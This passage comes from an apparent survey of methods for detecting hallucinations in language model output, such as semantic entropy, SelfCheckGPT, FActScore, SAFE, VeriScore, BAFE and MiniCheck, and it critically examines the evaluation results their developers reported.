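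Kuhn and colleagues' method samples several answers and clusters them by two-way entailment. A small NLI model takes the question and two answers and predicts whether each answer implies the other. The answers share a cluster only if both implications hold. For example, "1 October 1998" implies "1998", but not the reverse, so the two go into separate clusters. When they checked 300 answers by hand, the model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, which has questions about a supplied passage.

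The last step is to compute the entropy over the clusters C:

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

The original version calculates P(C) from the model's token probabilities, which makes the method gray-box. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) added a "discrete" version that needs only text. It sets P(C) to the share of sampled answers that fall in cluster C.

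Suppose ten answers fall into clusters of 7, 2 and 1. The discrete version gives

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The score is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, and ten answers each with a different meaning score ln 10, or about 2.30.

This risk score applies to the question as a whole, so it is 0.80 whether the user saw an answer from the cluster of seven or the lone outlier. SelfCheckGPT would rate the outlier as much riskier because it compares the samples with the text the user received.

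Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, using ten answers per question. They labeled an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, was above 0.3. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the clusters gave AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.66, so on TriviaQA most of the benefit didn't require probabilities. The model's answers to TriviaQA questions had an average of 3.89 different meanings when it got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. The best sampling temperature was 0.5, which users of closed models may no longer be able to set.

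In their *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect confabulations, a narrower category than hallucinations. They define these as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein on one attempt and a wrong variant on the next. The definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently, such as a misconception learned from its training data. Cross-model checks such as SAC3, which also put the question to a second model, are one attempt to detect these consistent errors.

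Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five datasets, with 400 test questions from each. They withheld the passages that came with some questions because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages. For each question, they drew ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy and one at temperature 0.1 to grade. GPT-4 judged whether the graded answer meant the same as the reference answer. They also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones.

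Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer. P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and uses the probability it gives to "true", had 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states had 0.687. The result that matters most for black-box use is that the discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the full one.

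Farquhar and colleagues report the averages without error bars, arguing that the spread reflects the choice of models and datasets more than the method. They instead cite the consistency of semantic entropy, which scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) improved as models grew, however, and they expected it might become more competitive on very capable ones. They also call their result a lower bound on how well semantic entropy finds confabulations, because the labels counted every wrong answer, including those the model gives consistently. For a user who wants to catch errors of all kinds, 0.790 is the relevant estimate rather than a lower bound.

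Longer texts need extra steps because a regenerated sentence may cover a different subject. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split the text into claims and had a model write six questions that each claim might answer. For "Pallow studied at Edinburgh", one question could be "Where did Pallow study?" GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, giving 18 new answers per claim, and the monitor averaged the entropy over the six questions. The test covered 150 claims about 21 people, 45 of them wrong. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But once the riskiest 20% of claims were rejected, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True).

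### Similarity graphs

Sorting answers into clusters forces a yes-or-no decision about whether they mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered 1998 in one sample and 1 October 1998 in two others. The clustering separated the year from the full date, so the monitor flagged a correct answer.

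Zhen Lin, Shubhendu Trivedi and Jimeng Sun proposed in 2023 to treat similarity as a matter of degree. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, describe how the method works. It builds a graph in which each answer is a point and each pair of answers has a link weighted by their similarity. It then computes the eigenvalues λ of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that has one eigenvalue of zero for each separate group of points. The risk score is

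EigV = Σ max(0, 1 − λ)

In the earlier example, ten answers form clusters of 7, 2 and 1. If similarity is 1 within clusters and 0 between them, three eigenvalues are 0 and seven are 1, so the score is 3, the number of meanings. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0 and 2/3, for a score of 1.33. This places them between one meaning and two, which seems a fair description of "1998" and "1 October 1998". However, when clusters are cleanly separated, the score ignores their sizes. Clusters of 7, 2 and 1 score 3, as do clusters of 4, 3 and 3, whereas semantic entropy is 0.80 for the first set and 1.09 for the second.

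A related score, similarity degree, rates a single answer by adding up its similarity to each of the other sampled answers. Valentin and colleagues compared it with the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT on TriviaQA, using ten samples for each. After calibration, similarity degree classified 79.3% of answers correctly and SelfCheckGPT 80.1%. The similar results are unsurprising because both methods use a small NLI model to look for contradictions between the answer and the samples.

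### Stated confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence takes one extra call instead of ten or twenty. Valentin and colleagues gave the model a question and a proposed answer and told it to reply with only the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the answer was correct. Mistral-7B, a small open model, both answered the TriviaQA questions and rated the answers.

The model's stated confidence had an accuracy of 0.735 after calibration. Its Brier score was 0.179, worse than SelfCheckGPT's 0.143. Three weaker scores in the same test all had an accuracy of 0.689 and an F1 of 0.816. A monitor that accepted every answer would get exactly those values if 68.9% of the answers were correct and correct answers were the positive class. Stated confidence had an F1 of 0.814, so by that metric it was no better than accepting every answer. SelfCheckGPT's F1 was 0.861, only 0.045 higher than that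 baseline.

Stated confidence did better on FEVER, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim. Its accuracy was 0.919, almost the same as the 0.918 from reading the probability of the word "True" directly. But on summaries from HaluEval, stated confidence scored 0.604, compared with 0.694 for the token probability.

Bouchard and Chauhan tested a coarser form, in which a model judging an answer could reply only "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure". On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the best such score had an AUROC of 0.51, barely above chance, compared with 0.88 for semantic entropy computed from 16 answers to the same problem. The format left the model no room to work through the problem before giving its verdict. Bouchard and Chauhan used GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and note that newer models or different prompts may do better.

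### Combining scores

No single score did best on all four of Valentin and colleagues' datasets, so they combined the scores with logistic regression, a standard way to turn several inputs into one probability. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 0.801 for the best single score to 0.859. Some of the inputs were token probabilities, so this isn't a purely black-box result. The calibration set held 80% of the dataset, or about 14,000 answers, although the researchers say the method needs relatively little labeled data.

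Combining monitors can also save money by reducing the number of model calls. In another test on TriviaQA, Valentin and colleagues combined SelfCheckGPT with a simpler form of P(True) that doesn't show the model its other answers. With three model calls in total, the pair performed as well as SelfCheckGPT alone did with nine.

Bouchard and Chauhan's ensemble is a weighted average of whichever scores a developer has, with weights tuned on graded answers. They converted each score to a confidence between 0 and 1. For semantic entropy, they divided the entropy by its maximum and subtracted the result from 1, so the clusters of 7, 2 and 1 answers give 1 − 0.80/2.30, or 0.65. They took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and drew 15 extra answers per question.

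The paper concludes that the ensemble "typically surpasses its individual components". On Gemini's answers, the ensemble had a higher F1 than the best individual scorer on only one of six datasets, the mathematics problems of GSM8K, by 0.62 to 0.58. It tied on two and was lower by 0.01 to 0.04 on the other three. By AUROC, it ranked first or second on four of the six.

Anyone with enough graded answers to tune the weights could use them to pick a single score instead, so a combination that only matches the best single score has little advantage. The choice would not have been hard here, because the score with the highest F1 was always either semantic entropy or the average probability that the samples don't contradict the answer. Both need only text, and on every dataset at least one of them had a higher F1 than the scores based on token probabilities, though sometimes by only 0.01.

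These F1 figures also treat correct answers as the positive class. Gemini answered 70% of the SVAMP problems correctly, so labeling every answer correct would have given an F1 of 0.82. The best single score reached 0.89.

### Combining scores with a limit on false alarms

An ensemble still leaves the developer to choose a threshold. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli combine scores in a way that lets the developer set the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α, in advance. They start with a calibration set of questions that the model handles well, 1,000 by default. When a new question arrives, the monitor computes a p-value for each of its K scores:

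p = (1 + number of calibration questions that score at least as high) / (1 + size of the calibration set)

A small p-value means that such a high score would be unusual for a question the model handles well. The monitor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position j with its own threshold:

threshold(j) = (j / K) × α / [(1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)]

Here ε is a safety margin that accounts for the limited size of the calibration set. The monitor flags the question if any p-value is at or below its threshold.

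With three scores, an α of 0.10 and an ε of 0.1, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.033 and 0.050. Suppose a question has p-values of 0.030, 0.032 and 0.200. The smallest is above its threshold of 0.017, but the second smallest, 0.032, is below its threshold of 0.033, so the monitor flags the question. Two fairly unusual scores are enough evidence together, although neither would be enough alone.

If the calibration set is large enough, the method keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α with a high probability, which the developer also chooses. This holds only if the calibration questions resemble the ones users will ask. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli calibrated on a mixture of CoQA and TriviaQA, and AUROC on those two datasets changed by less than 0.003. This suggests that the ranking is stable, but the mixture included both datasets, and a stable AUROC doesn't establish that the false-alarm rate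 stayed at or below α.

Their main comparison covers four models and three datasets. The combined method had the highest AUROC in 10 of the 12 model-dataset pairs, beating the best single score by 0.002 to 0.012. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it had the highest recall in all 12, by margins ranging from almost zero to 0.056. Across a wider set of models, datasets and labeling methods, its average AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.875 for the graph-based EigV score and 0.872 for a simple average of the scores.

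In the same test, the version of semantic entropy that counts samples beat the one that uses token probabilities in all 12 cases, by 0.07 to 0.20. This contradicts the *Nature* paper, in which Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly. The result favours users who can see only text, but it also suggests that implementation details can matter as much as the idea behind a method.

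The labels probably raised the AUROCs of all the consistency-based scores. On CoQA and TriviaQA, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli counted a question as free of hallucination only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers had a ROUGE-L above 0.3 against the reference, so a question with 17 right answers and three wrong ones counted as a hallucination. Varied answers therefore tend to give a question both a hallucination label and a high risk score. The AUROCs of around 0.95 on TriviaQA measure how well the scores predict inconsistent answers as well as wrong ones. They are not comparable with the 0.790 reported by Farquhar and colleagues, who graded a single answer to each question.

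### The same methods as a rival's baselines

In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) proposed a monitor that needs only one more answer. They ask the question again but begin the model's reply with either "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". An NLI model then compares the new answer with the original, and a contradiction raises the risk score. They tested this on GPT-3 with 5,949 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and 3,610 from NQ-open, which come from Google searches. The table gives AUROC.

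| Method | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.739 | 0.680 |
| Ordinary entropy | 0.735 | 0.681 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.665 | 0.638 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.700 | 0.651 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 0.730 | 0.681 |
| New method, "It must be" | 0.746 | 0.723 |
| New method, "I am not sure but it could be" | 0.727 | 0.741 |

Semantic entropy came last on both datasets. In the *Nature* paper it had beaten ordinary entropy by 0.10, but here it lost by 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.04 on NQ-open. One possible reason is the length of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked for full sentences, which a model can phrase in many ways, so merging paraphrases removes a lot of irrelevant variation. In Joo and colleagues' examples, GPT-3's answers are mostly names, dates and short phrases, so there is less to merge, but a clustering mistake does just as much harm. Length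 can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kuhn and colleagues had found a gain on the short answers of TriviaQA.

The implementation may also have affected the results. Joo and colleagues link to the code that Kuhn and colleagues released in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues later changed how the method estimates entropy from a limited number of samples, because cluster "probabilities" could otherwise exceed one. A rival's test may therefore use an older version of a method, or settings that its developers would not have chosen.

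The new method's lead on HotpotQA is also uncertain. It beats answer probability by 0.007, which is about the standard error of a single AUROC on a test of this size. The best opening phrase differs between the datasets, and a developer who had chosen "I am not sure but it could be" would have done worse on HotpotQA than with answer probability, ordinary entropy or SelfCheckGPT. The result on NQ-open is stronger, because both phrases beat every baseline by at least 0.04.

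### What developers' own tests can establish

These tests are most convincing when they change one part of a method and keep the rest fixed. Manakul and colleagues compared all five variants of SelfCheckGPT on the same passages, so the gap between the variants that match words and the one that judges contradiction can't come from an easier set of questions. Kuhn and colleagues computed the cluster count and the entropy from the same answers, which isolates what the probabilities add. Developers have little to gain from tilting comparisons between versions of their own method, and readers can learn from these comparisons which parts improve detection.

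Developers' comparisons with other people's methods are weaker evidence, even when made in good faith, because developers know their own method best, have usually tried several settings for it, and tend to choose tasks that suit it. Two of these papers tested the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT on the same GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, and got different results. Manakul and colleagues found it clearly better than the model's token probabilities on biographies, but Joo and colleagues, who used short factual questions, found it slightly worse on one dataset and level on the other. Joo and colleagues also used eight samples instead of 20 and a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1.0. The different task, the smaller number of samples or the lower temperature could have removed the lead.

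A developer's test therefore can't establish that a method is better in general, and the size of the method's lead is especially unlikely to hold in other settings. A result deserves more weight when it recurs in papers promoting different methods. For example, disagreement between samples predicted error better than chance in every one of these papers that measured it, including those that used it only as a baseline.

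These papers contain little evidence on whether the scores still work on newer models. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli did test Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, and found that the versions of semantic entropy that count samples performed poorly. The model's long answers nearly always differed somewhat in meaning, so clustering them by meaning gave little information. On CoQA with this model, their combined method did worse than two of the scores it combines, the graph-based score and plain word overlap.

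## Developers' own tests of retrieval-based monitors

Retrieval-based monitors work in several steps, and a mistake at any step can produce a wrong verdict. Most of their developers wanted to measure how factual a model is on average, rather than to flag errors for a user, and some of the best-known accuracy figures apply only to that average.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose a model writes two sentences about Edith Pallow, the invented botanist: "Pallow studied at Edinburgh and published a guide to Orkney's plants in 1958. It won a medal the next year and is still a delight to read." She actually studied at Glasgow. The medal is real, but her Wikipedia page doesn't mention it.

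The table shows one way to split the answer into claims, with verdicts from two sources of evidence.

| Claim | Her Wikipedia page | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Pallow studied at Edinburgh | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Pallow published a guide to Orkney's plants | Supported | Supported |
| The guide came out in 1958 | Supported | Supported |
| The guide won a medal | Unsupported | Supported |
| The guide won the medal in 1959 | Unsupported | Supported |
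| The guide is still a delight to read | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| **Share supported** | **33%** | **67%** |

If the monitor discards the last claim as an opinion, the scores rise to 40% and 80%. The same answer, which contains one factual error, can therefore score from 33% to 80%.

Splitting a text into claims can produce one such as "It won a medal", and a search for that would find nothing useful because "It" has lost its referent. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, point out that FActScore took the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography without naming the actor. SAFE adds a step that rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. A splitter can also drop or invent claims. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, use the example of a sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher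 and food critic. A splitter that returned only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician" would hide the errors, while one that added "Charles Babbage was a dancer" would cause the model to be marked wrong for something it never wrote.

The search can miss evidence that exists. FActScore's automatic version reads five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The biography correctly states that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but that fact is on the film's page, not Flaherty's, so FActScore rejects it. SAFE searches Google instead, with five queries per claim by default.

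The model that gives the verdict can misread good evidence or rely on its own assumptions instead. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that one checker accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. They also sorted 30 wrong verdicts from their most accurate checker by cause and found that most of the errors began with the search. In 70% of cases, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. In another 17%, other passages distracted the checker from the right one. Only 3% were plain misjudgments of the right passage.

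The last step, aggregation, is simple in FActScore:

score = supported claims / all claims

This formula gives every claim equal weight, so the claim about Pallow's university counts as much as the remark about her prose. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists equal weight as one of the method's three assumptions. The other two are that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

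A monitor that must show or withhold the whole answer needs a different rule, such as flagging any answer in which it finds an unsupported claim. Even if the monitor wrongly rejects only 3% of true claims, it will flag about 60% of fully correct answers that contain 30 claims, assuming its errors are independent (1 − 0.97³⁰).

### How splitting changes the score

Min and colleagues used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to split text into claims, and showed it worked examples. One example contains the statement that in 1963 Michael Collins became one of the third group of astronauts selected by NASA. The example splits this into five claims, each adding a detail to the one before. The first is that Collins became an astronaut, and only the fifth includes the year.

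Suppose the rest of a biography contains ten correct claims. If the model gets the year wrong, only the last of the five claims about the selection fails, and the score is 14/15, or 93%. If the model writes the same sentence about someone who was never an astronaut, all five fail, and the score is 10/15, or 67%. A splitter that kept the statement whole would give 10/11, or 91%, in both cases. Overlapping claims therefore give some errors five times the weight of others, depending on which part of the sentence is wrong.

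The human annotators who revised InstructGPT's splits of text into claims for Min and colleagues divided claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

Wanner and colleagues took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 models and changed only the method of splitting them into claims. They counted a claim as valid if it followed from the sentence it came from. A prompt from an earlier dataset called WiCE produced an average of 20.0 valid claims per biography, FActScore's own prompt about 32, and a new prompt based on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism 42.3. The biographies' FActScores also changed with the method. An error that affects one claim lowers the score by 5 points in a biography with 20 claims, but by 2.4 points in one with 42.

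Wanner and colleagues prefer the method that produces the most valid claims, because small claims make it easier to pinpoint an error. But their count also goes up when a splitter states one fact in several overlapping ways, as in the Collins example, so a higher count doesn't guarantee a fairer score.

### FActScore against human labels

To test FActScore, Min and colleagues asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI (which searches the web before answering) for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, ranging from famous to very obscure. Freelancers checked each claim against English Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. They labeled 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims as supported, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of PerplexityAI's.

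The automatic version has an error rate below 2%, according to the paper's abstract. This error rate is the difference, in percentage points, between the automatic and human scores for a whole system. More than 2% of the individual verdicts can be wrong, because opposite mistakes cancel out. For example, if 40 of 100 claims are unsupported, and a monitor misses ten of them but wrongly flags ten supported ones, it correctly estimates that 60% are supported despite getting 20 verdicts wrong.

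Min and colleagues therefore also report F1 for finding unsupported claims, which depends on the individual verdicts. The table compares the two measures, and each cell gives the results for InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, in that order. Inst-LLaMA is a small open model. The "second check" accepts a claim only if its words are also likely according to a separate model that draws on Wikipedia text.

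| Checker | Gap from human score (points) | F1 for unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every claim | 42.5 / 58.3 / 71.5 | 71.4 / 58.3 / 30.9 |
| ChatGPT, no search | 39.6 / 31.7 / 3.3 | 40.0 / 25.4 / 25.4 |
| ChatGPT with search | 5.1 / 6.8 / 0.8 | 87.5 / 80.2 / 65.8 |
| Inst-LLaMA with search | 14.1 / 17.1 / 0.1 | 78.7 / 61.9 / 51.1 |
| Inst-LLaMA with search and second check | 1.4 / 0.4 / 9.9 | 83.2 / 70.5 / 53.3 |

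No single checker kept its error below 2 points on all three systems. That accuracy claim holds only if the tester picks the best checker for each system, which requires the human scores that the automatic version is meant to replace. Min and colleagues suggest running two versions on any new model and reporting how well they agree.

The checker whose estimate came closest to the human score was not the best at finding errors. ChatGPT with search had the highest F1 on all three systems, but it tended to label unsupported claims as supported, so it overestimated the scores of InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Without search, ChatGPT came within 3.3 points of PerplexityAI's human score, yet its F1 was 25.4, lower than flagging every claim would score. F1 is the more relevant measure for a monitor. Search clearly improved it, but it fell as the systems made fewer errors, partly because the errors were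 harder to find and partly because F1 tends to fall with the base rate.

The labels measure support in Wikipedia rather than truth. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found that three were correct. They chose biographies partly because the facts are specific and Wikipedia covers them well. A trial on summaries of ten research papers had a gap of 7.4 points.

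### SAFE and the word "superhuman"

Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), a project led by Google DeepMind. SAFE follows the usual steps, but before searching, it drops claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question. The original version used GPT-3.5 for the verdicts.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, SAFE agreed with existing human labels on 72% of 16,011 claims in its developers' test. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76 cases, the human label in 19, and neither in five. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human annotation.

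The paper concluded that "LLM agents can achieve superhuman rating performance", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry's claims, objected that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker" rather than better than a real fact-checker. He called the description misleading, "like saying that 1985 chess software was superhuman". VentureBeat agreed that the developers needed to test SAFE against experts and say more about the human raters. Its article includes no reply from the developers.

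Song and colleagues note that the developers evaluated SAFE only on FActScore's biography data, so the human labels came from the freelancers whom Min and colleagues hired through the website Upwork. These freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, listed fact-checking among their skills and had passed a two-hour qualification test. The description "underpaid crowd worker" is therefore a little harsh, but they weren't professional fact-checkers working with all the usual sources.

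The instructions given to the freelancers matter more than their pay. The freelancers had to rely on Wikipedia alone and mark any claim it didn't contain as unsupported, while SAFE could search the web. If a true claim was missing from Wikipedia, a freelancer who followed the instructions would get it wrong, but SAFE could still get it right. The freelancers also had to mark some true claims as irrelevant because they depended on an earlier false one. For example, if an actor never appeared in a certain programme, the claim that the programme is a TV show was irrelevant.

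It's unclear how many of SAFE's wins came from these rules. Only three of the 30 unsupported claims that Min and colleagues rechecked had support outside Wikipedia, which suggests that gaps in Wikipedia explain a minority of the wins. Random carelessness isn't an obvious explanation either, because two freelancers labeling the same biography agreed on 88% to 96% of claims.

Neither The Decoder nor VentureBeat reports who settled the 100 disagreements, and the result depends entirely on those judgments. A judge who used Google would share SAFE's source of evidence, and a developer who knew which verdict was SAFE's might favour it without meaning to.

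If the judgments were sound, 100 cases are enough to show that SAFE was usually right when it disagreed with the freelancers, since the 95% confidence interval around 76% runs from about 67% to 84%. But the sample covers only disagreements, and both could be wrong on the 72% of claims where they agreed. If every shared verdict was right, SAFE's accuracy was 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76, or 93%, and the freelancers' was 77%. If one in ten shared verdicts was wrong, the figures fall to 86% and 70%. SAFE leads by 16 points in both cases, so the data show how it compares with these freelancers' labels, but not how accurate it is or whether it would beat an expert.

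### VeriScore and claims that nobody can check

FActScore and SAFE try to check nearly everything in an answer, which works better for biographies than for advice or explanations. Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to skip opinions, advice and fiction and extract only verifiable claims, those that describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The claim extractor receives each sentence with its neighbours, so it can replace pronouns with names during extraction. The number of claims extracted from GPT-4's text varied sensibly with the type of writing, from 2.31 per sentence in continuations of nonfiction books to 0.03 in short stories.

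Three raters compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from texts from eight sources, and chose SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. They complained that SAFE extracted trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number" and split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims. However, Song and colleagues had instructed the raters to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was built to produce. To save time and money, they also ran SAFE without its relevance check, which removes unwanted claims. They argue that this check often removes good claims too. The comparison shows that VeriScore's splitter works as intended, but not that the whole monitor finds more errors.

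In Song and colleagues' study, people checked 320 of the extracted claims against Google results. They judged 176 supported and nine contradicted, and found the results for the other 135 inconclusive. VeriScore combines the last two groups as "unsupported", so the search results hadn't settled 94% of the claims in that category. One of these was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both the tigers and the period, but none contradicted the claim. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, such claims are unknown and don't count as hallucinations. Song and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell whether an unsupported claim is made up.

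VeriScore's final score has another feature that suits comparisons between models better than monitoring. It combines precision, the share of claims that are supported, with a measure of whether the answer contains enough supported claims. The target number, K, is 26 for biographies:

recall = min(supported claims / K, 1)

VeriScore is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A short biography with 13 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. A longer one with 26 supported claims and 14 unsupported ones scores 0.79. Someone comparing models may want to reward detail this way, but a monitor that used this score to decide which answers to show would rank the less reliable biography higher.

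Researchers still use VeriScore. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster version, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on training models to write more factual long answers, uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as its main metric. A newer model may interpret the evidence better, but it can't judge a claim soundly when the search results don't contain the answer.

### BAFE and the trouble with search snippets

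Zhao and colleagues proposed BAFE, which combines FActScore's source, Wikipedia, with SAFE's, Google Search. BAFE first checks a claim against a Wikipedia page and accepts the claim if the page supports it. Otherwise, it rewrites the claim to stand alone, runs one Google search and checks the claim again.

The test used 786 claims from 18 biographies written by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. Three university students with full internet access labeled every claim, and the majority verdict counted as correct.

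| Monitor | Agreement with human majority | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

SAFE agreed with these students 84% of the time, compared with 72% for the freelancers in its own test. The two tests used different claims and some different models, but the result is consistent with the idea that SAFE and the freelancers disagreed partly because the freelancers could use only Wikipedia.

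BAFE's lead over SAFE amounts to about 38 claims. Because the claims come from only 18 answers, a few unusual biographies could account for much of the difference. Agreement, like accuracy, can also be high for a monitor that misses every error if most claims are true. In a separate experiment, BAFE rated 90% to 95% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies as supported. On text like that, a monitor that never flagged anything would agree with people about as often as BAFE did here. BAFE's second search is designed to reduce the number of true claims it rejects. Recall and the false-alarm rate would show whether BAFE mainly does that or also catches more errors.

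Zhao and colleagues attribute SAFE's errors to its use of search snippets, the short extracts that Google shows under each result. In one of their two examples, SAFE rejected the true claim that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays, because the snippets left out the parts of his Wikipedia page about his stage career. Some snippets also contained notes such as "Missing: career plays", which mean only that a page lacks those search words. In the other example, SAFE rejected the true claim that the film *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations. Its five searches kept returning a snippet that read "75 wins & 50 nominations. Academy Awards, USA", and SAFE counted all 50 as Academy Award nominations.

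Both examples are plausible, but two cases can't show how often snippets cause errors. The overall comparison doesn't isolate the effect of snippets either, since BAFE also reads page titles, deletes the "Missing" notes and searches less often. Song and colleagues provide some independent support, because they found that snippets often lacked the background needed to judge complex claims.

Another experiment suggests that the choice of source may matter less for a model's average score. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia passages in SAFE's procedure. The modified version's counts of supported and unsupported claims had correlations of 0.93 and 0.82, respectively, with the original's. But both versions' counts tend to rise with answer length, and the two versions could produce similar counts while flagging different claims.

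### MiniCheck, a trained document checker

The monitors above mostly use a general-purpose language model for each verdict, which becomes expensive when an answer contains dozens of claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) replaces that model with a small one trained only to check claims against documents. Its largest version has 770 million parameters. The checker takes one document and one claim, usually a whole sentence, and gives a score between 0 and 1. A claim counts as supported if it scores above 0.5. If there are several documents, only one needs to support the claim.

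The developers' main contribution was the training data. They had GPT-4 write examples in which the checker has to combine information from different sentences. For the claim "Pallow studied at Glasgow", GPT-4 might write one sentence stating that Pallow was a student of Professor Reid and another stating that Reid taught only at Glasgow. Only the two together support the claim. GPT-4 then writes a document containing both sentences and a nearly identical one without the second, which doesn't support the claim. A checker that only looks for familiar names would give both documents the same verdict. A second method starts from real documents, summarizes parts of them and removes one sentence at a time to find which claims lose their support. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, to which the developers added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing dataset of human-written sentence pairs.

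For the test, the developers combined ten existing human-labelled datasets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact, which covers summaries, answers based on search results, and claims checked after they were written. The table gives balanced accuracy and the cost of checking all 13,000 test examples.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (best earlier small checker) | 70.4% | $0.20 |
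| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |

This is the basis for the original claim that MiniCheck matches GPT-4 at less than one four-hundredth of the cost, although its standing fell after researchers relabelled the benchmark. Small changes in accuracy would hardly affect such a large cost advantage. The comparison is fairly strict, because the developers used one threshold for all ten datasets instead of tuning it on each.

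A checker as accurate as GPT-4 still makes many errors. Both checkers scored only 59% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by specialists, but more than 85% on another dataset, REVEAL. If 5% of claims are unsupported, and a checker catches 75% of them and accepts 75% of the rest, only 14% of the claims it flags will be unsupported.

The same paper tested whether claim decomposition improves the verdict. The developers split each sentence into its separate facts, usually two to four, and accepted the sentence only if the document supported all of them. Decomposition raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points but doubled its cost, and it lowered MiniCheck's balanced accuracy by 1.4 points. In *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022) had also found that finer splitting doesn't always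 help. Splitting can still show a user which part of a sentence is wrong, and the *MiniCheck* paper notes that it may be necessary for finding the right documents.

LLM-AggreFact supplies the document with each claim, so it doesn't test the search for evidence. In the sample of errors Min and colleagues examined, 70% occurred because the search hadn't found direct evidence. A better document checker would not have fixed those errors.

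## Independent benchmarks that run many monitors under one protocol

When two teams test different monitors, their results can differ because of the questions, the model, the sampling or the labels as well as the monitors. A shared protocol keeps those other factors fixed. For each prompt in OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues store one answer, five further samples, the token probabilities, the model's internal states and a label from GPT-4o-mini. Each monitor uses only the stored data that its level of access allows, and the same program computes every AUROC. A difference in AUROC between two monitors can then come only from the monitors or from how the testers implemented them.

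Results still depend on implementation, because the testers have to adapt methods built for one task to work on many others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their versions may not match every original configuration. They also left out the prompt variant of SelfCheckGPT, the variant that performed best in its developers' test.

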